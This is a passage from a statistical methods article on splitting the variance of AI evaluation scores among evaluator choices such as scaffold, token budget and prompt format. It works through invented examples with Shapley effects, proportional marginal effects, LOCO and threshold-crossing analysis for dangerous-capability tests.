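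The remaining variance includes the noise for every group of inputs. It is 74.6 when only the budget is known and 138.6 when only the scaffold is known. When both are known, 34.6 remains, and this should be the value of the empty group. But Shapley's rule sets that value to zero, so the first input in each ordering gets credit for all the noise. Each input comes first equally often, so they split the noise equally, at 17.3 squared points each.

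| | No noise | Explained variance | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 40.3% | 36.4% | 41.2% |
| Budget | 59.7% | 54.0% | 58.8% |
| Noise | – | 9.5% | – |

An evaluator who applies double Monte Carlo or the nearest-neighbour method to noisy scores will get the shares in the last column, because both methods estimate remaining variance. These shares look like a proper set of Shapley effects because they are positive and sum to 100%. Noise shifts them by only about one point here, but with five attempts instead of 50, the noise variance would be 346 and the shares would be 45.3% and 54.7%. Noise also produces positive shares for choices that have no effect. For example, a prompt format with no effect, chosen independently of scaffold and budget, would be assigned a third of the noise variance, or 3.2% of the total variance with 50 attempts.

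Another approach is to treat the noise as an input. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020), a review, describes a "seed variable" that represents all the randomness and has its own Sobol' index. Owen and Prieur suggest treating the error term of a linear model the same way. With Shapley effects, however, if the amount of noise varies by configuration, the noise's share depends on how the noise is modeled. In the example, the share is about 9.3% if one random shock, scaled up or down, affects every configuration, but 6.4% if each configuration has its own independent shock. Each test run gives a score for only one configuration, so we can't tell from the data which description is right. Reporting the 9.5% that the choices leave unexplained doesn't require choosing between them.

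### Subtracting the noise

Cho and Joseph prove that noise adds the same constant to the remaining variance of every group, even when some configurations are noisier than others. The constant is the average noise variance, so an evaluator can estimate and subtract it.

With repeated test runs, the noise estimate is the sample variance of the scores within each configuration, averaged with the weights in $P$. With one test run of $n$ independent pass-or-fail attempts, $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ estimates the noise variance of the observed success rate $\hat p$. In the example, subtracting 34.6 from the total and from each remaining variance restores the shares of 40.3% and 59.7%. The noise estimate has its own error, so subtracting it can make a small remaining variance negative. Cho and Joseph set such values to zero.

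A planned experiment with one test run per configuration needs a slightly different correction. Noise in the four configurations' scores makes them look more spread out than they are. In the example, this noise adds on average 23.0 to the total variance and 11.6 to the variance explained by each choice alone, so these are the amounts to subtract. Without the correction, the shares would be about 40.9% and 59.1%.

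Both corrections assume that errors in different configurations are independent, but evaluators normally give every configuration the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and an equal shift in every score doesn't change the variance between configurations. Suppose half of the 34.6 in the example came from such a shift. The observed variance would be 346.3, and subtracting the full 34.6 would remove twice as much noise as it contains. So with a shared task list, an evaluator should subtract only the variance between attempts at the same task, which takes more than one attempt per task to measure.

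### Resampling whole tasks

The shares still contain random error after the shift is corrected. In the example, with 50 independent attempts in each configuration, a first-order approximation gives the scaffold's share a standard error of 8.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 24% to 57%. With 355 attempts per configuration (five at each of 71 tasks, as in the earlier cost estimate), the standard error would be about 3 points if the attempts were independent.

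The two rare pairings cause about 94% of that error variance, although they make up only 20% of evaluations. They are the configurations that show whether the scaffold or the budget made the difference. Running 80 attempts in each rare pairing and 20 in each common one reduces the standard error from 8.4 to 7.2 points with the same total number of attempts.

Shared tasks help too, for the same reason that they complicate the noise correction. For two configurations with scores $A$ and $B$,

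$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B),$$

and the covariance is positive when both find the same tasks hard. Wang gives an example with two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At a success rate of about 50%, a difference has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis treats the two sets of results as independent. Comparing the models task by task lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many attempts per task as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

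Resampling whole tasks, like the earlier resampling of whole laboratories, accounts for this automatically. The evaluator keeps all attempts at a task together across every configuration and recalculates the noise correction along with the shares. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each share gives an interval. Tasks that involve the same simulated network should stay together as one unit.

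Resampling single attempts within each task would cover only run-to-run variation. The bootstrap in Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque instead measures the error from sampling configurations of a deterministic computer model. A Shapley effect can't be negative, so an interval that starts slightly above zero is no evidence that a choice matters.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory treats tasks, prompts and graders as samples from larger populations and estimates a variance for each. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, divides the work into a G-study, which estimates the variances, and a D-study, which uses them to decide how many items and raters a test needs. If $N$ items, $V$ prompts and $J$ graders are fully crossed, with $R$ repeats, the variance of the average score is

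$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{J}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{prompt}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{grader}}}{NJ}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}\times\text{grader}}}{VJ}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{NVJR}.$$

Adding items does not reduce the second, third and sixth terms, so an evaluator who uses only one prompt and one grader cannot reduce them by collecting more data.

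*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, applies this approach to language models. In its April 2026 version, three models graded 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, as safe or unsafe. Messing crossed the graders with five wordings of the grading prompt, three temperatures and eight repeats, which took 50,760 calls and cost about $12. The largest component, at 43.9% of the variance, was the interaction between item and grader: the graders disagreed about which responses were unsafe more than about how many. Prompt wording accounted for about 4%. Messing projects that doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the average by 38.7%, while keeping only one grader would raise it by 106%. (MLCommons, which paid Messing's salary for this work, also publishes AILuminate.)

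Confidence intervals can mislead when an evaluator ignores the variance terms that don't shrink with more data. In a test on human preference data with 2,000 matches between chatbots, ordinary 95% intervals from one grader and one prompt contained the right answer only 78% of the time. The intervals contained it more often with 100 matches, because more data made them narrower without moving them closer to the average over all graders and prompts.

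Messing also reanalysed the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, using 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six scaffolds. The leaderboard's intervals account only for variation between repeated runs on the same 89 tasks, and separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and for how well each model suits each scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The model–scaffold interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

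These components depend heavily on which prompts count as admissible. For MMLU, the general knowledge test, Messing dropped a fifth prompt, which did not ask for a single-letter answer, because many of the answers to it were cut off. Marking those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70% of the variance of the average score. A variance estimated from only three graders is also rough.

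A crossed random-effects model uses a sample of scaffolds to estimate how much scores vary across scaffolds in general, and it lists interactions separately. Shapley effects describe particular configurations with stated probabilities, and they divide all the variance, including interactions, among the choices. In the balanced version of the invented example, the standard formulas for two random factors give variances of 100 for scaffold, 300 for budget and 25 for their interaction, or 23.5%, 70.6% and 5.9% of the total. The Shapley effects are 27.1% for scaffold and 72.9% for budget. The random-effects figures mean little here, because two scaffolds are far too few to say much about scaffolds in general.

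Shapley effects reflect the correlation between choices, unlike random-effects components, but they don't show how many tasks or runs an evaluator should add. A sensible approach is to estimate the noise by treating tasks, repeats and graders as random effects, and to use Shapley effects only for the choices the evaluator made.

### Percentage points or log-odds?

An input's Shapley effect depends on the scale of the score, but not on how the input is labelled. The main alternative to percentage points is log-odds, $\log\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$ for a success rate $p$, which Bulut used for coding agents. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

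In the example with correlation 0.6, the scaffold's share is 40.3% whether scores are measured in percentage points or log-odds. The choice of scale matters more when some scores are very low. In another invented model, all four configurations are equally likely. The simple scaffold scores 1% with the small budget and 50% with the large one, and the extended scaffold scores 10% and 60%. The scaffold's share is 3.6% in percentage points and 15.5% in log-odds. The log-odds share is larger because going from 1% to 10% adds only nine points but multiplies the odds of success by 11.

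Percentage points suit questions about how often an attack would succeed, or why two published percentages differ. Log-odds are better for questions about underlying ability, especially when some configurations score near the floor or ceiling. On AILuminate, where 94% of responses were safe, the change of scale raised the item–grader share from 44% to 87%. Messing used the linear scale because the test-planning formula requires variances that add up in score units.

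Log-odds are also awkward for dangerous-capability tests, because a model often fails every attempt and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. The usual fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts. No successes in 50 attempts then becomes −4.6, and no successes in 355 attempts becomes −6.6. The same score of 0% would therefore produce different variance shares depending on how many times the evaluator ran the test.

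## Can a choice that does nothing receive credit, and do other measures avoid it?

A choice is inert if it has no effect on the score once the other choices are fixed. Even with exact scores, an inert choice can get a large Shapley effect if it is correlated with a choice that matters. An alternative measure, the proportional marginal effect (PME), gives an inert choice zero unless another choice duplicates it exactly. When two choices always go together in the records, finding out which of them affects the score requires new tests.

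### How an inert choice gets a share

Suppose the score is simply $Y = X_1$, and that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. Knowing $X_1$ explains all of the variance, which is 1. Someone who knows only $X_2$ can still make a good guess at the score, $rX_2$, and that guess has variance $r^2$. So $X_2$ adds $r^2$ if it comes first in the ordering and nothing if it comes second:

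$$\text{Sh}_2 = \frac{r^2 + (1-1)}{2} = \frac{r^2}{2}, \qquad \text{Sh}_1 = 1 - \frac{r^2}{2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, Shapley effects assign 40.5% of the score's variance to the second input, even though the score doesn't depend on it. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, call the effect "Shapley's joke" and credit Iooss and Prieur with observing it.

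An input with a tiny effect also receives credit through correlation. In Cho and Joseph's example $Y = X_1 + X_2 + 0.001X_3$, the input $X_3$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$ and a Shapley effect of 20.3%.

We can extend the invented example with correlation 0.6 by adding two prompt formats, plain and structured, that do not affect the score. In one version of the record, the extended scaffold always comes with the structured format and the simple scaffold with the plain one. In the other, 90% of evaluations follow this pattern, and the format is independent of the budget given the scaffold. The table shows the variance that each group of choices explains, in squared percentage points.

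| Known choices | Format always matches scaffold | Format matches 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 225 | 144 |
| Scaffold | 225 | 225 |
| Budget | 289 | 289 |
| Format and scaffold | 225 | 225 |
| Format and budget | 329 | 310.3 |
| Scaffold and budget | 329 | 329 |
| All three | 329 | 329 |

In the 90% case, format's share in squared points is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(144) + \tfrac{1}{6}(225-225) + \tfrac{1}{6}(310.3-289) + \tfrac{1}{3}(329-329) = 51.5,$$

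or 15.7% of the variance. Scaffold gets 30.8% and budget 53.5%. Without format on the list, scaffold had 40.3% and budget 59.7%, so format takes credit from both, even though its only connection to the budget runs through the scaffold.

If format always matches the scaffold, format and scaffold each receive 24.8% and budget receives 50.4%. The calculation gave the same shares earlier, when compaction duplicated the scaffold, even though compaction might well affect scores and format, by construction, doesn't.

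More duplicates reduce each share further. Suppose the record has five entries that always change together, such as scaffold, format, tool set, memory handling and retry rule. Each gets 11.8%, and the budget's share falls to 41.0%. A reader looking at each entry alone would think it mattered little, although together the five get more credit than the budget. Cho and Joseph describe the extreme case, in which all $p$ inputs are perfectly correlated and each gets $1/p$, however many of them are inert.

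### Is the credit a mistake?

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, argue that a measure of importance should be zero exactly when the output doesn't depend on the input, and that it shouldn't change with the correlation between that input and the others. Shapley effects meet neither condition. They also question the axioms behind Shapley's rule. The rule averages over every group of inputs, and they find it unclear why an input's performance should count in the groups that predict the output badly, which are most of them. They also see no reason why importance should add up to a fixed total, especially when inputs interact.

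Their complaint that a Shapley value has no clear meaning is less convincing here, because a Shapley effect is at least a definite quantity, an average gain in explained variance. They also accept that Shapley values may be useful in computer experiments where the user controls the input distribution. An evaluator who chooses $P$ has similar control, but one who takes $P$ from published records does not.

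Defenders of Shapley effects see them as a measure of information. On this view, it is reasonable for inputs that determine each other to get equal shares, as Owen and Prieur derived, and an imperfect stand-in deserves partial credit for the information it provides. Iooss and Prieur present this sharing as a solution to the problem of correlated inputs. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that the sharing happens but doubt that it solves the problem.

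The two views lead to different advice about what to standardise. Suppose a government institute wants published scores for this model to agree more closely, and it can persuade all evaluators to use the same setting for one choice while their other habits stay as they are in the 90% case. The variance falls from 329 to 100 if everyone adopts the large budget, and to 225 if everyone adopts the extended scaffold. It stays at 329 if everyone adopts the structured format, although format's 15.7% share might have suggested that standardising it would remove about a sixth of the disagreement.

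Suppose the institute only wants to understand the scores already published, and the reports describe the prompts but not the scaffolds. Comparing only evaluations with the same format would reduce the variance from 329 to 185 on average, because format is correlated with the unreported scaffold. If the reports also stated the scaffold, knowing the format would not reduce the variance further.

The information view correctly describes what a Shapley effect measures, but the effect is the wrong measure for deciding what to standardise, as the critics argue. Herin and colleagues similarly regard credit to a stand-in as potentially valuable when exploring which inputs might be connected to the output, but as a drawback when identifying inputs that can safely be ignored.

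### Proportional marginal effects

PME changes the weights on the orderings. A Shapley effect gives every order the same weight. Herin and colleagues instead start from the remaining variance $w(u)$, the variance left on average when every input outside $u$ is known, and give more weight to orders in which this quantity stays small for longer. If $C_k(\pi)$ is the set of the first $k$ inputs in order $\pi$, then

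$$\text{PME}_j = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{\pi} p(\pi)\Bigl[w\bigl(P_j(\pi)\cup\{j\}\bigr)-w\bigl(P_j(\pi)\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad p(\pi) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{d}\frac{1}{w\bigl(C_k(\pi)\bigr)}.$$

The weights sum to one and no gain is negative, so the shares are non-negative and sum to 100%, as Shapley effects do.

With only scaffold and budget on the list, the remaining variances are 40 for scaffold, 104 for budget and 329 for both. The order with scaffold first has a weight proportional to $1/(40\times 329)$, and the order with budget first has one proportional to $1/(104\times 329)$. Scaffold therefore comes first with weight 72.2%, when it gains 40, and second with weight 27.8%, when it gains 225:

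$$\text{PME}_{\text{scaffold}} = \frac{0.722\times 40 + 0.278\times 225}{329} = 27.8\%.$$

The budget gets the other 72.2%. With two choices, this is the proportional value calculated earlier from the ratio 40 to 104.

An inert choice has a remaining variance of zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Herin and colleagues replace each zero with the same small positive number and let that number shrink toward zero. As it shrinks, all the weight moves to the orders that start with the inert choices. In the 90% case, format comes first in those orders and receives no credit, so its PME is 0%. Scaffold and budget get 27.8% and 72.2%, the same shares as when format is left out.

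Herin and colleagues prove that their measure gives every inert input zero and every other input a positive share, provided that no input is an exact function of the others. The exact-match case breaks this condition. Format and scaffold both have a remaining variance of zero, because either one can replace the other. The general formula still applies and gives them 13.9% each. Format should get zero, but this error doesn't reduce the budget's share. Under their measure, the budget keeps its 72.2% however many duplicates of the scaffold are added, whereas its Shapley effect drops from 59.7% to 50.4% with one duplicate and to 41.0% with four.

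The drop from 13.9% to zero is abrupt. Even if 99.9% of evaluations match, format's PME is zero, and the difference from the exact-match case comes entirely from the remaining 0.1%. Suppose a record has just one mismatch, a run of the extended scaffold with the plain format and the large budget. Format gets no credit if that run scores 50%, but if it scores 30%, the scaffold gets none, because format then accounts for everything the scaffold seemed to explain. It makes sense for that run to be decisive, since only it separates the two choices, but a single noisy test is too little evidence for such a conclusion.

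PME also differs from the Shapley effect when every input matters. In the example, scaffold's Shapley effect varies with the correlation, but its PME is 27.8% at every correlation strictly between −1 and 1, because a stronger correlation shrinks both remaining variances by the same factor. PME stays exactly constant here because the example is symmetric, but Herin and colleagues found more generally that PME was less sensitive to correlation in their test cases. PME also tends to give larger shares to the strongest inputs. In a model of a robot arm with eight correlated inputs, all of which affected the result, the most important input had a Shapley effect of 35.4% and a PME of 48%. The order of the other inputs also changed, with the angle of the second segment ranking third by Shapley effect and second by PME.

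The Shapley effect is still suited to explaining why published scores disagree, while PME comes closer to describing how the model responds to each choice. Both use the same group variances, so an evaluator who has calculated one can get the other without more test runs. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023), an application to radiation doses from CT scans, recommends using them together. A choice with a sizeable Shapley effect and a PME near zero probably has little effect itself but is correlated with another choice that does affect the score.

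### Noisy records and PRIME

Noise in the scores can easily make an inert choice's PME nonzero. In the 90% case with 50 attempts per configuration, the average noise variance is 34.6, and failing to subtract it adds that amount to every remaining variance. Format's PME then becomes 11.6%, while its Shapley effect rises only from 15.7% to 17.3%. Subtracting an estimate of the noise helps, but the resulting PME will seldom be exactly zero.

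Cho and Joseph's proportional inclusive marginal effects (PRIME) deal with this by screening the inputs first. The method:

1. chooses a starting set of inputs with a linear regression;
2. adds an input if it improves predictions by more than a margin for random error;
3. removes any input whose loss would not worsen predictions by more than that margin;
4. calculates PME for the inputs that remain and gives the others zero.

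The margin grows slowly with the number of inputs, and for a set of three it is about 1.5 estimated standard errors.

Screening improved PRIME's results in the noisy ten-input test described earlier. At the highest correlation, it reduced the error from 13% to 10% with 100 data points and from 6% to 4.5% with 500. The five inert inputs usually got exactly zero credit.

Screening followed by ordinary Shapley effects is less reliable. In the same test, with 100 points, it often gave substantial credit to two of the inert inputs. Any weak stand-in that survives the screening can still receive a large Shapley effect through its correlation with another input, but its PME will be small.

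PRIME's supporting theory assumes continuous inputs, which suits token budgets but not scaffolds or prompt formats. For a record with a few configurations, an evaluator can apply the same idea by comparing formats within each pairing of scaffold and budget, dropping format if the differences look like noise, and calculating PME for the remaining choices. Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none, particularly if few runs break the usual pattern.

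The other limitation arises when two inputs match exactly. Screening keeps only one of them, and Cho and Joseph note that the one it keeps gets all the credit. In the example, either scaffold or format would get 27.8% and the other would get zero. This result has no more evidence behind it than PME's equal split, though it looks more decisive.

### Leave-one-out measures

Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer a simpler measure called LOCO, for "leave out covariates". It is the increase in squared prediction error when a predictor loses one input:

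$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(f(X)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_{-j}]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

This is the total Sobol' index before dividing by the variance, so it has the same weakness when inputs are correlated. In the 90% case, it correctly assigns format 0% of the variance and assigns budget 31.6%. Scaffold looks almost irrelevant at 5.7%, because format and budget together predict it well. In the exact-match case, scaffold and format both get zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest leaving out correlated inputs as a group. Removing scaffold and format together lowers the explained variance by 40 squared points, or 12.2% of the total.

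Their recommended version divides LOCO by the part of the input's own variance that the other inputs can't predict. With the simple scaffold coded as 0 and the extended one as 1, this gives 250 in the 90% case, and the square root is 15.8 points. That is a sensible summary of the scaffold's effect, since switching scaffolds adds 10 points at the small budget and 20 at the large one. The budget's figure is 25.5 points, and its actual effects are 20 and 30. The correction doesn't always work as well when effects are nonlinear. It also requires a numerical code for each input, and there is no natural way to number three different scaffolds.

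Verdinelli and Wasserman also define a "decorrelated" LOCO, the value LOCO would have if the input were independent of the others. In the 90% case it gives the same 15.8 and 25.5 points, and zero for format. Calculating it requires scores for combinations that rarely occur. Only 1% of evaluations in the example have the simple scaffold, the large budget and the structured format, so 100 independent runs have a 37% chance of including none. The evaluator has to estimate the missing scores with a statistical model, and in one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations this made the estimate of decorrelated LOCO much too small.

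When two inputs always match, the decorrelated measure can't be estimated for either. The records are consistent with any value, so a confidence interval would be infinitely wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman say that preferring such an interval to a small Shapley value is "a matter of opinion". But an evaluator deciding what to standardise is clearly better off learning that the data can't separate scaffold from format than receiving a figure of 24.8% for each.

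### Does the impossibility result apply?

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the model relies more on the first. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it orders every pair of inputs without ties.

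The proof takes four lines and was checked with the program Lean. It assumes that for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A complete ranking has to place one of these inputs above the other. A stable ranking is the same for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

This assumption doesn't hold for the exact Shapley effects of evaluation choices. The function $f$ is one AI model's expected score on one test, and $f$ and $P$ together determine a single set of shares. Nothing is retrained, so there are no alternative models that could give different shares. Caraker and colleagues make an exception for a process that always produces the same model. Shapley effects and PME also allow ties, which the theorem's definition of completeness rules out.

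The theorem does matter when an evaluator fits a surrogate to a record. Surrogates trained with different random seeds may predict scores equally well even though some rely on scaffold and others on format. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable importance rankings in 68%. They recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 separately trained models and accepting ties. Averaging would stop the ranking of scaffold and format from changing with the seed, but if the two always match in the record, the only justified result is a tie.

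### Prediction and intervention

The next table compares the results for the invented example. The first four rows are percentages of the variance, and the last two are in percentage points of the score. The table gives the square root of the decorrelated measure.

| Measure | Format, always matches | Scaffold, always matches | Budget, always matches | Format, 90% | Scaffold, 90% | Budget, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
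| Shapley effect | 24.8% | 24.8% | 50.4% | 15.7% | 30.8% | 53.5% |
| PME | 13.9% | 13.9% | 72.2% | 0% | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| PRIME, if screening works | 0% or 27.8% | 27.8% or 0% | 72.2% | 0% | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| LOCO | 0% | 0% | 31.6% | 0% | 5.7% | 31.6% |
| Decorrelated LOCO | No answer | No answer | 25.5 | 0 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| Real effect of changing this choice alone | 0 | 10 or 20 | 20 or 30 | 0 | 10 or 20 | 20 or 30 |

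We know the last row only because we invented the example. In the exact-match case, the same record could come from a model whose score depended only on format, not on the scaffold. Every other entry in the first two columns would be the same.

To distinguish these possibilities, the evaluator can run the extended scaffold with the plain format, a pairing nobody has tried. If the scores are 20% at the small budget and 50% at the large one, changing the format made no difference to that scaffold. If they are 10% and 30%, the format was responsible for the whole improvement. Scores in between would mean that both contribute. The evaluator should also run the simple scaffold with the structured format, because a structured prompt might help only when the scaffold is simple. At the rough prices given earlier, each new pairing would cost about $3,550 if the evaluator scores both budgets from the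 same long attempts. With 355 independent attempts in each configuration, the difference between 30% and 50% would be more than five standard errors.

In the 90% case, the record contains some mismatched runs, but the evaluators who produced them may be unusual. If they also spent more engineering time, an analysis of the record would attribute the effect of that extra work to the prompt. Verdinelli and Wasserman similarly warn that causal versions of Shapley values are valid only if no unmeasured factor affects both the inputs and the output. A planned experiment avoids this problem because one team runs every pairing with the same tasks, budget and engineering time. Gringras's crossed experiment on question format and scaffold did this on a small scale.

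## What changes when the concern is crossing a danger threshold?

A safety decision often depends on whether any realistic setup gets a model past a danger threshold. The variance of the scores can be small even when the danger is real. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the threshold is 25%, the model passes it with the larger budget. If evaluators use the two budgets equally often, the scores have a standard deviation of 12.5 points. If only 1% of evaluators use the larger budget, the standard deviation drops to 2.5 points, even though the model can still pass the threshold.

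AISI therefore argues that policymakers and developers need estimates of the ceiling, not scores at one fixed budget. Reaching the ceiling may take more money than skill, since AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that gains from larger budgets required no particular technical sophistication from the operator.

The ceiling also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. One attempt with 50 million tokens uses as many tokens as 25 attempts with 2 million each. If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance of solving the same task, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. But if the 5% means that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, repeating short attempts gains nothing. A usable threshold has to specify the tasks and the number of attempts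 as well as the success rate.

### Target Shapley effects

Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, adapted Shapley effects to questions such as whether a river will overflow its dyke. They replace the output with an indicator. For a threshold $t$,

$$I_t(X) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(X) \ge t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

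The value of a group of choices is the variance in the probability of crossing that those choices explain:

$$v_t(u) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\Pr(f(X)\ge t \mid X_u)\bigr).$$

The target Shapley effects are the gains averaged over all orderings, as before. They divide a total variance of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a configuration drawn from $P$ crosses the threshold. Like ordinary Shapley effects, the shares are non-negative and sum to 100%.

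The next table applies this to the invented example with correlation 0.6. The simple scaffold scores 10% with the small budget and 30% with the large one, and the extended scaffold scores 20% and 50%.

| | Threshold 15% | Threshold 25% | Threshold 40% | Score itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations that cross | All but simple with small | Both with the large budget | Only extended with large | – |
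| Total variance | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 329 |
| Explained by scaffold alone | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 225 |
| Explained by budget alone | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 289 |
| Scaffold's share | 50% | 18% | 50% | 40.3% |
| Budget's share | 50% | 82% | 50% | 59.7% |

At a threshold of 25%, the model crosses with the large budget and not with the small one, whichever scaffold is used. The scaffold's Shapley effect is still 18% of the variance in crossing, but only because the scaffold is correlated with the budget.

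At a 40% threshold, the model needs both the extended scaffold and the large budget to cross, so the two choices get equal shares. The budget has a larger effect on the score, but the indicator doesn't measure how far a score falls below the threshold.

The shares are also equal at 15%, but in this case it is because either improvement is enough on its own. A defender would have to deny an attacker both improvements to keep them below 15%, whereas denying either one would keep them below 40%. The target Shapley effects are the same in both cases, so the defender can't use them to determine which situation applies.

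Target shares can also be very sensitive to which budgets the evaluator includes. In the earlier version of the example with a middle budget of 10 million tokens, the model scored 20% with one scaffold and 35% with the other at that budget. Under that version's correlated weights, the scaffold's target share at the 25% threshold is 47%, compared with 18% without the middle budget. Its ordinary Shapley effect rises only from 40.3% to 43.4%. The target share changes so much because the middle budget is the only one at which the choice of scaffold determines whether the model crosses the threshold.

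### When crossings are rare

A high threshold usually creates strong interactions, because a configuration crosses it only when several choices are favorable at once. In the balanced version of the example, the interaction between scaffold and budget accounts for 2.9% of the variance in the score but a third of the variance in whether the score crosses 40%. Shapley effects divide each interaction equally among the choices involved, so the choices' shares tend to become more equal as crossings become rarer.

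Il Idrissi and colleagues found this pattern in a model of the first French COVID-19 wave with 20 independent inputs. They asked which inputs determined whether demand for intensive care would exceed a given number of beds. At the lower thresholds, the date lockdown took effect had a share above 50%. At 200,000 beds, which 2.2% of the 5,000 simulations exceeded, all 20 inputs had shares close to one twentieth.

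Il Idrissi and colleagues' flood example had six inputs in three correlated pairs, and a flood probability of 0.45%. From 200,000 simulations, they estimated shares of 24.3% for the river's flow rate, 22.6% for friction and 16.7% for the downstream water level. They attribute the shares of the other three inputs, around 12% each, to interactions.

The 12% attributed to the river's length is hard to believe. Length varied only between 4,990 and 5,010 metres, which by the formula changes the water level by about half a centimetre. Its only correlation was a weak one with the river's width, which also mattered little. The 12% more likely comes from the nearest-neighbour estimator, which used only about 900 floods and can assign importance to inputs that have almost no effect. Some of the convergence in the COVID-19 example may have the same cause.

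*Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) confirms that these estimators become noisier as crossings get rarer. It proposes importance sampling, which draws more samples from the region where crossings occur and then corrects for the oversampling. This helps, but the method still relies on nearest neighbours, which work poorly with more than about ten input variables.

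The June 2026 method of Monteiro and colleagues avoids nearest neighbours and uses only inputs that crossed the threshold. Let $P_u$ be the distribution of the inputs in $u$ overall, and $q_u$ their distribution among the crossings. The share of the indicator's variance that $u$ explains is

$$\frac{v_t(u)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{q_u(X_u)}{P_u(X_u)}\right]-1\right),$$

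where the average is over the crossings. In the invented example at 40%, every crossing has the extended scaffold, compared with half of all evaluations, so the ratio is 2. The scaffold alone therefore explains $(0.4/0.6)\times(2-1)$, or 67% of the variance, which matches 0.16 out of 0.24 in the table.

Monteiro and colleagues tested the method on a linear function of 30 correlated inputs with a crossing probability of about 1 in 1,000. With 5,000 crossings per estimate, repeated estimates were close to the reference values for all but one input. The method did worse on a forest-fire model with ten inputs and a crossing probability of about 1 in 10,000. Three ways of estimating $q_u$ gave similar results, but these differed from the reference values. The method also produces an error bound without new simulations, but the bound doesn't account for this kind of bias.

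Ordinary random sampling would take about five million draws to find 5,000 crossings at 1 in 1,000. By Monteiro and colleagues' rule of thumb, even estimating a crossing probability of 1 in 100 to within 10% takes about 10,000 draws, which would cost $35.5 million at the earlier rough price of $3,550 per test run. With a dozen configurations, running each one costs far less and works no matter how rare crossings are under $P$.

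### Near misses and missing crossings

Random error in the scores distorts target shares more than ordinary ones, because a small error can move a configuration across the threshold. Suppose an evaluator makes 50 independent attempts in each configuration and compares the observed scores with the 25% threshold. The simple scaffold with the large budget has an expected score of 30%, but its observed score falls below the threshold in 22% of such tests. The extended scaffold with the small budget has an expected score of 20%, but its observed score exceeds the threshold in 19% of them.

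The evaluator would therefore get the correct shares of 18% and 82% only about 63% of the time. About 33% of the time the shares would be 50% each, and about 4% of the time they would be reversed. With 355 independent attempts per configuration, the shares would be correct about 97% of the time. If an expected score is almost exactly at the threshold, no practical number of attempts will be enough to determine which side it is on.

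If none of the tested configurations cross the threshold, or all of them do, the indicator has no variance and the target shares are undefined. When none cross, the undefined shares are not evidence of safety, because an untested configuration might still cross. In the example with three budgets, an evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would see a top score of 35%, below the 40% threshold, but the extended scaffold reaches 50% with 50 million tokens.

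### Searching for the highest score

To find out whether a model can cross a threshold, an evaluator should look for the configuration with the highest score. A choice can be essential to reaching that score and still have a small variance share. Suppose that in the invented example only 5% of evaluators use the extended scaffold, half use a large budget, and the two choices are independent. The scaffold's Shapley effect is then 9.6%, but no configuration without the extended scaffold scores above 30%.

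*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about tuning learning algorithms. In its example, one setting has two possible values and another has $m+1$. Each setting has one good value, which adds one point to the result. If all values are equally likely, the settings contribute variances of $1/4$ and $m/(m+1)^2$. With ten values, the second setting gets only 26% of the variance, although both settings add the same amount to the best result. An evaluator who gave equal weight to one good scaffold and a growing number of poor ones would eventually shrink the share attributed to scaffold choice in the same way.

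They propose measuring a group of settings by the best result reachable when only those settings can change from a baseline $b$:

$$v_{\max}(u) = \max_x f(x_u, b_{-u}).$$

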